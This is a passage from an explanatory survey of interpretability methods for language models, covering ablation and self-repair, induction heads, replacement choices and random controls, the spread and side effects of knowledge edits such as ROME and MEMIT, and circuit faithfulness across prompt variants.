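A more basic limitation is that the check measures only the size of an effect. In the three-neuron network, patching along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ changes the output from −1 to 1, and so does copying the whole state. The ratio of the two effects is exactly 1, so the patch passes the check. Liu and Chen's approach would detect the problem, because holding $h_2$ at 0, its value on every ordinary input, returns the output to −1.

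## What does it show when removing a component breaks a skill, or fails to?

Ablation tests whether a model needs a component for a skill by removing the component and checking whether the skill survives, but the result can mislead. The skill may survive even though the component normally helps produce it, because the rest of the model can compensate. Removing a component that has no special connection with the skill can also break it by damaging everything the model does.

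### Self-repair

A component adds its output to the residual stream, which directly raises or lowers the answer's logit and also changes the outputs of later components. The direct effect is the component's own contribution to the logit, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is the change in the logit when a researcher ablates the component and recomputes the later layers.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that the total effect was smaller than the direct effect in most layers of a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. This is unexpected, since losing a useful component should also disrupt whatever depends on it. McGrath and colleagues gave the model 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, and replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts. When they did this at layer 18, the attention heads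 in layer 20 contributed more to the answer than they had in the intact model. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the most likely token, lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. The paper calls this the Hydra effect, and the more general term is self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it by comparing the two effects. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the right token, and ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, then

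$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect} = -0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$$

Ablating single attention heads on ordinary text in several families of models revealed self-repair, in which the rest of the model compensates for the missing head, in many of the later layers. The amount of compensation varied greatly from one token to the next and sometimes exceeded what was lost, so no fixed correction can recover a head's contribution from its ablation score.

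Part of the 0.3 can come from rescaling. Before computing the logits, a model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions grow. Suppose the right token's logit is 10, the head supplies 0.5 of it, and the smaller divisor makes the rest 2% larger. The new logit is $1.02 \times 9.5 = 9.69$, a drop of 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component's output has changed. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat that figure as rough.

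Another part comes from components that normally counteract the head. If a head raises a logit by 1 and a later neuron responds to the head's output by lowering the logit by 0.7, together they add 0.3. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

Finally, a backup component may do more of the same job when the main one is removed. The best-known example comes from GPT-2 Small's name-completion task, described earlier, where the right answer was "Anna" and the wrong one "Tom". In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three main heads that copy the right name. The logit difference between the two names fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To check that this increase mattered, they removed the main heads again but held the backup heads at their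 normal outputs, and the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Removing the main and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

All three processes can operate at once. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ablated ten name-copying heads in GPT-2 XL and found that the rest of the model compensated by 0.97 logits. Other components contributed 0.51 more, heads that normally suppress the predicted name suppressed it by 0.32 less, and rescaling added the remaining 0.14.

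In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that apparent "repair" after ablation reflects coupling between components that is already active in the intact model, rather than something that switches on when a part fails. They studied four models that judge statements true or false, and gradually weakened the signal from one or two important neurons instead of deleting it. A component that switched on after a failure would do nothing at first and then respond suddenly. Most of the components they tested responded roughly in proportion to the change, and 68 of 81 had a slope reliably different from zero. The evidence comes mainly from one task, though seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 Small's name-completion circuit also followed the pattern.

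How self-repair affects a localisation claim depends on what causes the repair. In the example of the opposing neuron, 0.3 is a fair measure of the difference the head makes, because the neuron cancels the rest in the intact model too. With backup heads, the ablation score understates what the main heads normally do. It still shows that the model can do the task without the main heads on those prompts, but it doesn't show that the unedited model does not use them.

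### Removing induction heads

Induction heads let a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the same text. If an article mentions "Priya Raman" and later reaches "Priya" again, an induction head makes "Raman" more likely. A previous-token head in an earlier layer records, at each position, which token came just before. At the second "Priya", the induction head uses these records to locate the token that followed the first "Priya", which is "Raman", and copies it. The procedure works for any sequence, even a meaningless one, so researchers can test it separately from the model's knowledge.

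Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, gave six models 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The first block is unpredictable, and a model can predict the second only by copying. Wang measured copying ability as the average loss on the first block minus the average loss on the second, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct next token. In each model, Wang chose the five heads that attended most strongly to the position an induction head should attend to, and replaced their outputs with averages. Wang also ablated a larger group of heads, which included most or all of the five. Wang formed these larger groups from the weights alone, based on how closely the directions that one head writes match those that another reads.

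| Model | Loss of ability without the five heads | Without the larger group | Without a random set as large as the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 60.8% | 94.7% (30 heads) | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 4.7% | 93.4% (47 heads) | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 3.6% | 108.5% (184 heads) | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 63.7% | 101.3% (32 heads) | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 60.0% | 86.2% (25 heads) | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 41.3% | 97.1% (443 heads) | 2.9% |

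The small percentages partly reflect the scale used to measure the damage, and they might lead someone who tested only GPT-2 Large to conclude that its five clearest induction heads hardly matter. In GPT-2 Medium, the loss on the repeated block rose from 0.20 to 0.62, which is a small increase compared with the loss of more than 12 on unpredictable tokens. But the typical probability given to the right token fell from 82% to 54% ($e^{-0.20}$ and $e^{-0.62}$). That is a serious decline, though much smaller than in GPT-2 Small, where the same calculation gives a fall from 81% to 0.05%.

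The rest of the explanation is that other heads can perform the same function. In GPT-2 Small, removing the main previous-token head destroyed 1.9% of the ability. Removing the group's other members except the five induction heads, 24 in all, destroyed 13.5%. Removing all 25 together destroyed 72.9%, nearly five times the sum of the separate effects. This is close to the OR gate described earlier.

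These results do not show whether the remaining heads changed what they were doing. They may have been copying all along, which would be ordinary redundancy. Rushing and Nanda informally observed that induction heads do not seem to undergo self-repair, which fits this explanation. Holding the remaining heads at their normal outputs, as Gong and colleagues did with the backup heads, would settle the question.

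The GPT-2 rows also don't show that larger models compensate better, because five heads are 3.5% of the heads in GPT-2 Small but only 0.7% of those in GPT-2 Large. Gupta and colleagues made a fairer comparison on the name-completion task by removing the same direct contribution, 0.5 logits, from Pythia models of different sizes. The 410-million-parameter model made up slightly more than the whole loss. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the output still fell by 0.38 logits.

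### Zero, average or resampled

The result of an ablation also depends on what replaces the missing output. Suppose a head outputs 6 when the right answer is "yes" and 4 when it is "no". Later layers subtract 5, so the model's preference for "yes" is +1 when the answer is "yes" and −1 when it is "no". On an unrelated task, the head always outputs 5, so it carries no information about that task, but a later component works only when the head's output is above 3.

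| Replacement | Value | Preference for "yes" when "yes" is right | Preference for "yes" when "no" is right | Unrelated task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 6, 4 or 5 | +1 | −1 | works |
| zero | 0 | −5 | −5 | fails |
| average | 5 | 0 | 0 | works |
| output from a "yes" prompt | 6 | +1 | +1 | works |
| output from a "no" prompt | 4 | −1 | −1 | works |

Setting the head's output to zero makes the model answer "no" to everything, five times as strongly as usual, rather than making it uncertain. It also breaks a task that doesn't depend on the head's signal. Replacing the output with its average removes the signal but keeps the constant 5 that later layers rely on. Replacing it with its value from another prompt, called resampling, can leave the answer unchanged or reverse it, depending on the prompt chosen, so researchers have to average over many prompts.

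Ahmad and colleagues put all these choices on one scale. They pair each prompt with a matched prompt that has the opposite answer. If $m$ is the midpoint between the component's outputs on the two prompts, $\Delta$ is its output on the matched prompt minus its output on the original, and $v$ is the replacement, the dose is

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the signal unchanged, 0 removes it, and −1 replaces it with the signal for the opposite answer. For a "yes" prompt in the example, $m = 5$ and $\Delta = -2$, so replacing the activation with zero gives a dose of −5, and replacing it with the average gives a dose of 0. But if three-quarters of the texts averaged were "yes" prompts, the average would be 5.5 and the dose 0.5, which would leave half the signal. In the models that Ahmad and colleagues studied, replacing a neuron's activation with zero or with its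 average gave a different dose for each pair of prompts.

Setting a component's output to zero can also make the component look less important than it is. Rushing and Nanda did this to a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where only the rescaling can change in response. On some tokens, the logit of the right answer rose, even though the head had been supporting that answer. They recommend avoiding zero or keeping the rescaling factor fixed. Wang used averages because zero tends to exaggerate a head's importance. But averages can also give later layers a value they would not normally receive. In the example, the head never outputs 5 on a yes-or-no question. A conclusion that holds with averages but not with resampled values may depend on that unusual state.

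### Random controls and unrelated tasks

Removing a component can do general damage even when its output is replaced with a sensible value. Removing five induction heads had its largest effect in GPT-Neo-125M, where it destroyed 63.7% of the model's copying ability, but removing 32 random heads destroyed 63.5%. The random sets were larger, so this does not prove that the five heads are unimportant, though it does show that copying in GPT-Neo breaks very easily. Wang treats the model as a caveat rather than evidence. In GPT-2 Small, removing five induction heads destroyed 60.8% of the ability, while removing matched random sets of five destroyed at most 1.4%.

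Comparing against one or two random sets is not enough, because their effects can differ widely. Removing the 24 other heads in GPT-2 Small's group destroyed 13.5% of the ability, compared with a median of 5.6% for five matched random sets. But removing one of those five sets destroyed 36.1%, so the 13.5% is not evidence that the 24 heads are special. Matching by layer can also fail, because the random sets may include heads from the group being tested. In Pythia-2.8B, the group was so large that Wang's layer-matched random sets had to include 222 of its heads, and removing those sets destroyed 90.5% of the ability. Removing sets of the same size from outside the group destroyed 2.9%.

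Removing random components usually does less damage than removing the chosen ones, so comparing the two leaves open whether a result is due to the chosen components or to the severity of the damage. Gong and colleagues controlled for this when they searched for backup heads. They ranked heads by how much more their own removal mattered once the three main name-copying heads were gone. The ranking identified the known backup heads with an AUROC of 0.94. They then picked the 16 sets, out of 5,000 random sets of three heads, that best matched the main heads in depth, damage to the task and overall change in the output. When they removed these sets instead, the AUROC fell to 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. The backup heads therefore responded to the loss of the main heads in particular.

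Random controls show whether removing other components would have damaged the skill as much. Researchers also need to test the model on unrelated tasks, to see whether removing the chosen components damages other skills. Removing the group of 184 heads from GPT-2 Large destroyed 108.5% of its copying ability, meaning the model did worse on the repeated block than on the first. But its loss also rose from 12.6 to 14.7 on the first block, where there is nothing to copy, and by 4.8 on ordinary text, so much of the effect was general damage. Removing the five induction heads from GPT-2 Small raised the loss on ordinary text by only 0.09, and some increase is expected because ordinary text contains repetition.

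Controls help less when an ablation has little effect. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for attention heads that use a word such as "marinated" or "friendly" to determine the meaning of "lamb". In Pythia-14M, they disabled two such heads by zeroing the weights that direct their attention. The model's representations then matched human judgments of meaning clearly less well than when they disabled two other heads in the same layer. In Pythia-410M, they found heads that attended to the informative word more consistently, even when its position or part of speech changed. Yet disabling six of these heads had only a tiny effect compared with controls, and no detectable effect in the layer whose representations matched human judgments best. Rivière and Trott suggest that other heads overlap with these in function. Alternatively, the six heads may attend to the informative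 word but contribute little to interpreting "lamb". We cannot tell which explanation is true by removing only these six.

### What dissociations prove

Neuropsychologists faced these problems long before language model researchers did. In a single dissociation, a patient with brain damage fails at one task but performs normally at another. The failed task may simply be harder, so the result doesn't establish that the two tasks depend on different parts of the brain. Similarly, damage to a language model that lowered every logit difference by 2 would break a task where the difference had been 1 but spare a task where it had been 5.

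A double dissociation adds a second patient with the opposite pattern. After surgery, the patient known as H.M. could repeat a short list of digits but could not form lasting memories of new events. Another patient, K.F., had normal long-term learning but could reliably repeat only one or two digits. Difficulty alone cannot explain both patterns, because if one task were simply harder, both patients should have done worse on it. Many neuropsychologists took such cases as evidence for separate systems, and researchers often interpret ablation studies of mathematics, code and language in the same way.

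David Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, gave a counterexample using an artificial neural network that pronounced words by way of their meanings. The network had no separate parts for concrete and abstract words, but it represented concrete words with more features of meaning. Damaging the connections from spelling to meaning impaired its reading of abstract words more. Severe damage to the "clean-up" connections, which turn a rough meaning into an exact one, impaired its reading of concrete words more. The two sets of connections had different functions, but neither was a system for reading one kind of word. Plaut also found that equally severe lesions could have quite different effects, which is another reason to use many random controls.

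In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording simulated the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and game consoles. They removed its roughly 3,500 transistors one at a time and checked whether Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining few hundred stopped some games but not others. The transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, and have no special connection with any game. Removing one can stop only Donkey Kong because, of the three games, only Donkey Kong happens to need its operation during the test. It would therefore be a mistake to follow the usual logic and call it a "Donkey Kong transistor".

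The standard reply is that artificial networks allow much better experiments than brains do. A brain injury is imprecise, affects one person once, and rarely comes with measurements from before the damage. McGrath and colleagues point out that in a neural network researchers know every parameter, can read every activation, and can run long series of interventions quickly. They can remove the same heads on thousands of prompts, put them back, and remove them again together with others. Gong and colleagues found the backup heads through combined removals, whereas the best method that examined only the intact model reached an AUROC of 0.67. Their ranking was much less informative on a wider set of mechanisms, where its average rank agreement with direct measurements of repair was 0.12 (1 is perfect).

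This reply answers the worries about imprecise lesions and single cases, but I don't think it answers Jonas and Kording. Their lesions were already exact and repeatable, and Jonas and Kording still found a "Donkey Kong transistor". But they used too few programs and didn't test what each transistor computed. With more programs, they could have seen whether removing that transistor also stopped other programs that used the same operation. Researchers can do the equivalent in a language model by testing an ablation on many more tasks, and by patching the component's output between prompts to find out what information it carries.

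## If one fact is edited, does the model reason with the new fact?

Unlike ablation, which removes something from a model, a weight edit can add something, such as a new fact. Researchers can then test whether the model uses that fact in answers the edit did not target.

### One edit and its consequences

Suppose a researcher has used ROME, the method that rewrites one MLP matrix, to move the Eiffel Tower to Rome. The easiest test repeats the prompt used for the edit, "The Eiffel Tower is in". A slightly harder one is a paraphrase, such as "Where can tourists find the Eiffel Tower?" A third checks that the Louvre is still in Paris. Most evaluations of editing methods stop there, but someone who believed that the tower was in Rome would also believe that it was in Italy. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call such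 further changes the ripple effects of an edit. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has six criteria, five of which apply directly to the tower:

| Criterion | Example prompt | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Subject aliasing | "La dame de fer is in the city of" | Rome |
| Logical generalisation | "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of" | Italy |
| Compositionality I | "The river that runs through the city of the Eiffel Tower is the" | Tiber |
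| Compositionality II | "The best-known monument of the 1889 World's Fair is in the city of" | Rome |
| Relation specificity | "The Eiffel Tower opened in the year" | 1889 |

In Compositionality I, the model has to combine the edited fact with a fact about Rome. In Compositionality II, it first has to identify the tower as the subject of the question. The sixth criterion, preservation, concerns relations with several correct answers. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, the model should still name Tyka Nelson as his sister.

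Cohen and colleagues took their facts from Wikidata, a public database. Some were recent additions that were probably not in the models' training data. The rest were false facts about randomly chosen subjects or subjects with much-visited Wikipedia pages. The researchers counted only edits that had worked on the original question, and only follow-up questions for which the model could already supply the other facts needed. For example, a follow-up question that depended on which river runs through Rome would be left out if the model could not already name the Tiber.

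Even so, weight edits averaged only 38% to 66%. Scores on aliases were at least 87% in every setting. In GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 26.5% on logical generalisation and about 38% on each kind of composition. It scored 37.6% on relation specificity, so most of the tested facts that should have stayed the same changed. Popular subjects were especially hard. In GPT-J, ROME's score for logical generalisation was 53.8% on random subjects but 5.5% on popular ones, perhaps because an edit to a popular subject affects more facts.

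The models reasoned much better with a new fact when it was in the prompt than when it was edited into the weights. Cohen and colleagues tested this by leaving the weights unchanged and putting the fact after the words "Imagine that". The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA then averaged 82.5% on random subjects, compared with 48.7% after editing with ROME. The model could therefore do much of the reasoning, but the edit had failed to supply the fact in a form the model could use.

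When an edit failed to carry over to related facts, the model usually gave something other than its old answer. In a sample of 200 of ROME's failures in LLaMA, the model avoided the question 45% of the time, with text such as "unknown", and produced a different wrong answer or unrelated text 34.5% of the time. It gave the old answer in the other 20.5%.

### Recent scores and an unexplained zero

In *SUIT*, Park, Kim and Jo (2025) ran the benchmark on 100 separate edits to popular subjects. They compared MEMIT with AlphaEdit and their own method, SUIT, two newer methods designed to disturb other knowledge less.

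| Criterion | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject aliasing | 13.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Logical generalisation | 18.8% | 21.0% | 25.7% |
| Compositionality I | 25.6% | 48.2% | 49.7% |
| Compositionality II | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Preservation | 7.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Relation specificity | 22.0% | 59.7% | 50.0% |

Park and colleagues do not explain the row of zeros, and there are two reasons to doubt that it shows edited models cannot do this kind of composition. First, the criterion can be met, since MEMIT scored 21.2% on it in GPT-2 XL when Cohen and colleagues edited popular subjects. Second, the right answer to a Compositionality II question is the new object itself, here "Rome", which the edit has just made the model more likely to produce, so we would expect a few correct answers by luck. Filtering may have left no usable questions, with the software recording an empty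 average as zero, or the methods may have failed every time. Without the individual questions and answers, the zeros are not evidence for either explanation.

MEMIT's 13.1% on aliases is also strange, given how easy aliases were in the original experiments. Many of its edits may have failed in this setup. The AlphaEdit and SUIT columns are more plausible. Both methods score perfectly on aliases but usually fail on logical consequences.

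Later work reports much higher scores. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 839 edits to popular subjects in LLaMA 3. On logical generalisation, MEMIT scored 58.3%, AlphaEdit 60.5%, SUIT 61.6%, and their own method, JNO, 72.1%. However, they gave every method the related facts as further edits. In our example, the method would receive "the tower is in Italy" along with "the tower is in Rome". The scores therefore measure how well a method can install a consistent group of facts, and are weak evidence of whether one fact spreads by itself.

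### Why two-step questions fail

Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) propose in *CaKE* that edits fail on two-step questions because the model looks up the two facts at different depths. Take the prompt "The currency used in the country that is home to the Eiffel Tower is the". An unedited model works out "France" in its early layers, at the end of the phrase about the country. In the middle layers, attention carries both this result and the information that the question is about a currency to the last token of the prompt. Later layers then look up the currency of France.

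To check this, Yao and colleagues copied activations from a 32-layer version of LLaMA 3 into a separate prompt that makes the model describe them. On two-step questions that the model answered correctly, the intermediate answer (here "France") first appeared around layer 6 at the end of the first phrase and around layer 13 at the last token. The final answer appeared around layer 19. They could detect the intermediate answer at the last token in 67.8% of these cases, compared with 17.7% of cases where the model could recall both facts but did not combine them.

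They also changed the intermediate answer. If the last token holds "France", replacing it with "China" should change the currency to the renminbi. Such replacements worked in 85% of cases in LLaMA 3 and 97% in Qwen2.5. Replacing the relation, for example "currency" with "capital", worked in only about 56%, so the evidence for the part of the account about relations is weaker.

ROME and MEMIT edit MLPs in early layers, and the edit takes effect when the key for the edited subject enters the changed matrix. The words "Eiffel Tower" do not occur in "The best-known monument of the 1889 World's Fair is in the city of". By the time the model has worked out which monument is meant, the computation has already passed the edited layer. The matrix never receives the tower's key, and later layers go on to supply "Paris". An edit to a late layer should have the opposite problem, because the model may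 have used the old fact before reaching it. Yao and colleagues tested this in LLaMA 3 by comparing ROME with WISE, a method that edits late layers:

| Method | Accuracy when the edited fact is the first step | Accuracy when it is the second step |
|---|---|---|
| ROME (early layer) | 16.7% | 7.8% |
| WISE (late layer) | 49.9% | 67.4% |

Both differences are in the predicted direction, but depth is only part of the explanation. ROME failed five times out of six even when the edited fact came first and the edited matrix received the right key. One reason may be that ROME's new value only has to make the model output "Rome", and need not encode everything the model uses to recall facts about Rome, such as its river. Order also doesn't always matter. In GPT-2 XL, ROME did equally well on both kinds of composition, although the depth account predicts that it would do better when the edited fact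 comes first.

Many models are poor at multi-step questions even before they are edited. On MQuAKE, a benchmark with questions of two to four steps, unedited LLaMA 3 answered 79.0% of the single steps correctly, but only 27.0% of the full questions. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) notes that edited models do even worse as the number of steps increases.

### Training an edit to spread

Yao and colleagues used their account to design a method, also called CaKE, that trains the model on small puzzles involving the new fact. Suppose the edit makes a person a citizen of Japan. In one puzzle, this person wears green, two others wear red and blue, and the model must give the citizenship of the person in green. This forces the model to recall the new fact late in the computation. In another, a book discusses Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, and the model must give the page that covers the person's country,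 so it has to recall the fact and then use it. The training adjusts small matrices added to the MLPs of all layers.

| Method (LLaMA 3, 8 billion parameters) | Single steps | Full MQuAKE questions |
|---|---|---|
| none | 79.0% | 27.0% |
| MEMIT | 76.3% | 11.5% |
| AlphaEdit | 66.1% | 10.1% |
| ROME | 86.8% | 17.6% |
| the same added matrices, trained on the plain fact | 66.0% | 27.6% |
| CaKE | 90.6% | 57.3% |

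The puzzles account for most of the gain, since training the same kind of added matrices on the plain fact gave only 27.6%. The puzzles mattered less with a 70-billion-parameter model, where training on the plain fact reached 53.2% and CaKE reached 65.4%.

*PropMEND* (Liu, Durrett and Choi, 2025) trains a second network to make the edits. This network takes the gradient that ordinary training on the new fact would produce and converts it into a better weight change. It is trained so that the edited model can answer questions about the fact's consequences. Once trained, it needs only the new fact to make an edit.

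Liu and colleagues first tested their method, PropMEND, on RippleEdits, where the answers to 31.9% of the follow-up questions appear word for word in the edited fact. A model can get these right by repeating what it has just learned, so the team scored the other questions separately, using a small Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Ordinary training on the fact raised accuracy on the word-for-word questions from 11.6% to 76.0% but lowered it on the others from 9.2% to 7.8%. MEMIT reached 12.7% on the others, and PropMEND reached 22.4%, the same as putting the fact in the prompt.

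Those scores are low partly because many of the questions concern obscure people and places that the model knows nothing about. Cohen and colleagues filtered such questions out, but filtering gives each model and method a different test. Liu and colleagues instead wrote a second benchmark, in which invented people have links to well-known things. In a typical case, the new fact is that Adam Jacobson was born in the U.S., and the model must name the currency of the country where he was born. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters answered 8.0% of these questions correctly before editing and 64.0% after editing with PropMEND.

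The improvement depended heavily on what the editing network was trained on. Accuracy fell to 34.7% with unfamiliar entities, 33.3% with unfamiliar relations and 17.7% when both were unfamiliar. A much larger editing network trained on more examples reached 98.5% on familiar material but still only 17.8% when both were unfamiliar, compared with 51.9% for putting the fact in the prompt.

### What would successful spread show?

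Suppose an edit makes a model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome instead of Paris, but the model still says that the Seine runs past it. This is evidence that the edit controls one response, but not that it controls what the model knows about the tower's location, which should also affect the answer about the river. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar inconsistency within single answers. After an edit, models trained to reason at length sometimes produced the new fact as the next token, then returned to the old one as they reasoned.

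If an edit doesn't change the model's answers to related questions, that does not prove the edited site is irrelevant to them. The model may look up the tower's location at one site when the prompt names the tower, and at another when it has to infer which monument is meant. The edited site would then support direct recall but not the whole capability. Researchers should also check that the model could answer the same kind of question before the edit, and that it can do so when the new fact is in the prompt.

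Correct answers about related facts would be much better evidence if the edit had been optimized only to make the model produce "Rome" after "The Eiffel Tower is in". If the edited model then said that the tower is in Italy, that the Tiber is the nearby river, and that the World's Fair monument is in Rome, the simplest explanation would be that later steps treat the edited value as the tower's location. That would support a claim about how the model can use information at the edited site, but not yet the claim that the unedited model gets the tower's location from there.

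Related facts may change after an edit because they overlap with the edited fact in the weights. *ChainEdit* (2025) describes earlier work that used the similarity between two facts' training gradients to analyse how edits spread. Huang and colleagues found that, with most methods, related facts were more likely to change correctly when pre-training had tied their parameters more closely to those of the edited fact. An edit might therefore change "France" to "Italy" without the model inferring anything. A useful control would be a set of facts that overlap just as much with the edited fact but should stay the same.

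Edits trained to spread to a fact's consequences are weaker evidence that a model reasons with the new fact, because the training rewards getting those consequences right by any route. CaKE is designed to make the model build new pathways for the fact, so its success cannot show that the unedited model already had them. PropMEND is more informative because it receives only the fact when it makes an edit. But it scores near-perfectly on familiar material and only 17.8% on unfamiliar material, which suggests that the editing network mostly learned how to prepare a model for particular kinds of question.

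### Damage to facts and general abilities

An edit can also spread to facts that should not change, because the keys of different subjects overlap. Park and colleagues split each key into a part that many subjects share and a part specific to its subject. On prompts about neighbouring facts, the shared part accounted for 68% of the squared size of MEMIT's effect and 81% of AlphaEdit's. SUIT removes most of the shared part before editing, which reduced the figure to 2%.

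A single edit usually does limited damage, but the damage accumulates as edits are added. Park and colleagues made 1,000 edits to LLaMA 3 in batches of 100. Their general score is the average over six benchmarks, five of language understanding and one of academic knowledge.

| Method | New facts produced | Neighbouring facts kept | General score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 100% | 63.4 |
| MEMIT | 76.2% | 28.2% | 60.8 |
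| AlphaEdit | 97.3% | 31.0% | 62.2 |
| SUIT | 99.7% | 74.2% | 63.0 |

MEMIT and AlphaEdit barely changed the general score, but the model lost about 70% of the neighbouring facts, so a stable benchmark average is weak evidence that an edit was precise. The average can also be unreliable. Qwen2.5's rose from 28.9 to 34.8 after MEMIT's edits, more likely because the model worded its answers differently than because its ability improved. When MEMIT made the same 1,000 edits to LLaMA 3 one at a time rather than in larger batches, the model produced none of the new facts and kept none of the neighbouring ones.

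Mathematical ability can collapse after fewer edits. Ren and colleagues tested reasoning, mainly in mathematics, after 10 and 100 edits. With ROME, accuracy fell by an average of 2.7 points after 10 edits and was close to zero after 100. AlphaEdit caused almost no loss. But AlphaEdit did not make the new facts usable in reasoning. After it had applied a full dataset of edits to Llama 3.1, the model gave the new answer to 69.5% of questions about the edited facts, but the right answer to only 8.6% of questions about their consequences. There is less evidence on code, because neither Park and colleagues' six benchmarks nor Ren and colleagues' main tests include programming.

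Ren and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for the damage. A model's activations vary a lot along some directions and very little along others. Let $s_k$ be the typical size of the activations along direction $k$, and $c_k$ the change that an edit causes in that direction. The relative change is

$$R_k = \frac{|c_k|}{s_k}$$

Suppose activations typically have size 10 in one direction and 0.01 in another, and an edit adds 0.1 in both. The change is 1% of the usual size in the first direction but ten times the usual size in the second. In layer 10 of Llama 3.1, the strongest direction is about 40 million times as strong as the weakest. If a hundred edits all push the same way, the relative change grows a hundredfold. Later layers may then receive activations with very different proportions from those they learned to process.

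As evidence, Ren and colleagues report that the edited facts became less reliable as the typical relative change grew, with rank correlations of −0.96 for MEMIT and −0.86 for ROME. They found no clear relationship for AlphaEdit. These correlations come from sequences of edits, so distortion and damage could both grow simply because the edits accumulate. A large change in a weak direction is also harmless if later layers don't use that direction. A better test would be to cancel an edit's effect in the weak directions alone and check whether the lost abilities return. Ren and colleagues present the account as a hypothesis to test.

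Whatever the cause, the collapse does not show that the model does mathematics in the edited layer. All later layers receive the disturbed activations, so repeated edits to stored facts could damage mathematics wherever the model computes it.

The newer methods limit the damage by restricting the weight change. AlphaEdit is supposed to do this by choosing changes that have no effect on keys collected from a sample of existing knowledge. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FisherEdit*, found that this restriction does very little at its default setting. It rules out only a few dozen of the thousands of available directions, and switching it off barely changed the results. Most of the protection came from a separate penalty on the size of the change. Their own method, FisherEdit, makes that penalty depend on the weight. It chooses the change $\Delta$ that minimises

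$$\lVert \Delta K_1 - E\rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta K_p\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i,j} F_{ij}\,\Delta_{ij}^2$$

The first term makes the new keys $K_1$ produce the required changes in output, $E$. The second protects earlier edits, whose keys are $K_p$. The third penalizes changes to a weight more heavily when $F_{ij}$, an estimate of how sensitive the model's predictions are to that weight, is larger. Yang and colleagues report that their method preserves general abilities better than earlier methods. Editing quality improved only slightly, averaging 88.8 in LLaMA 3 compared with 87.7 for AlphaEdit.

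Losses that are low after 1,000 edits may grow with more edits. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) confirmed that AlphaEdit is stable up to 3,000 edits, but found that it deteriorates after about 5,000. Large numbers of edits also harmed reading comprehension, commonsense reasoning and the model's ability to refuse unsafe requests. SUIT deteriorates too. After 5,000 edits to LLaMA 3, the model still produced 95.8% of the new facts but had kept only 19.5% of the neighbouring ones.

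## Does a mechanism found on one set of prompts or in one model hold for others?

Researchers usually work out a mechanism on one narrow set of prompts in one model, so they have to check whether it holds for other prompts and models.

### Circuits and faithfulness

A model can be drawn as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs, with an edge wherever one component's output feeds into another. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges. A circuit is a subset of the nodes and edges that a researcher proposes as the mechanism for a task. Much of this research uses indirect object identification, the name-completion task described earlier, with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct answer is "Mary".

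To find a circuit automatically, researchers estimate how much the answer depends on each edge, average the estimates over many prompts, and keep the highest-ranked edges. They then test the circuit by replacing everything outside it with activations from a counterfactual prompt. Here the counterfactual prompt has an unrelated name in place of the second "John", so it no longer indicates whether Mary or John should receive the drink. If $m$ is the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", the circuit's faithfulness is

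$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $G$ is the whole model, $C$ is the model with only the circuit intact, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every edge replaced. If these give logit differences of 3, 2.4 and 0, the faithfulness is 0.8. It can exceed 1, because a circuit may leave out components that normally lower the right answer. It can also fall below 0, if the circuit does worse than no circuit at all.

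### The same task in different words

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether a circuit found on one version of a task stays faithful on another. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, found a separate circuit for each variant in up to three models, and kept 5% of the edges each time.

For name completion, one variant names the answer first ("Mary and John") and another names it second ("John and Mary"). A third is in the passive and ends "John was given a drink by". In a fourth, two people give a third person a drink, and a fifth calls the people "Person X" and "Person Y". The table shows some of the results, with the faithfulness of the circuit found on the variant being tested in brackets.

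| Circuit found on | Tested on | GPT-2 Small | Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| answer named first | answer named second | 0.52 (0.85) | 0.85 (0.99) |
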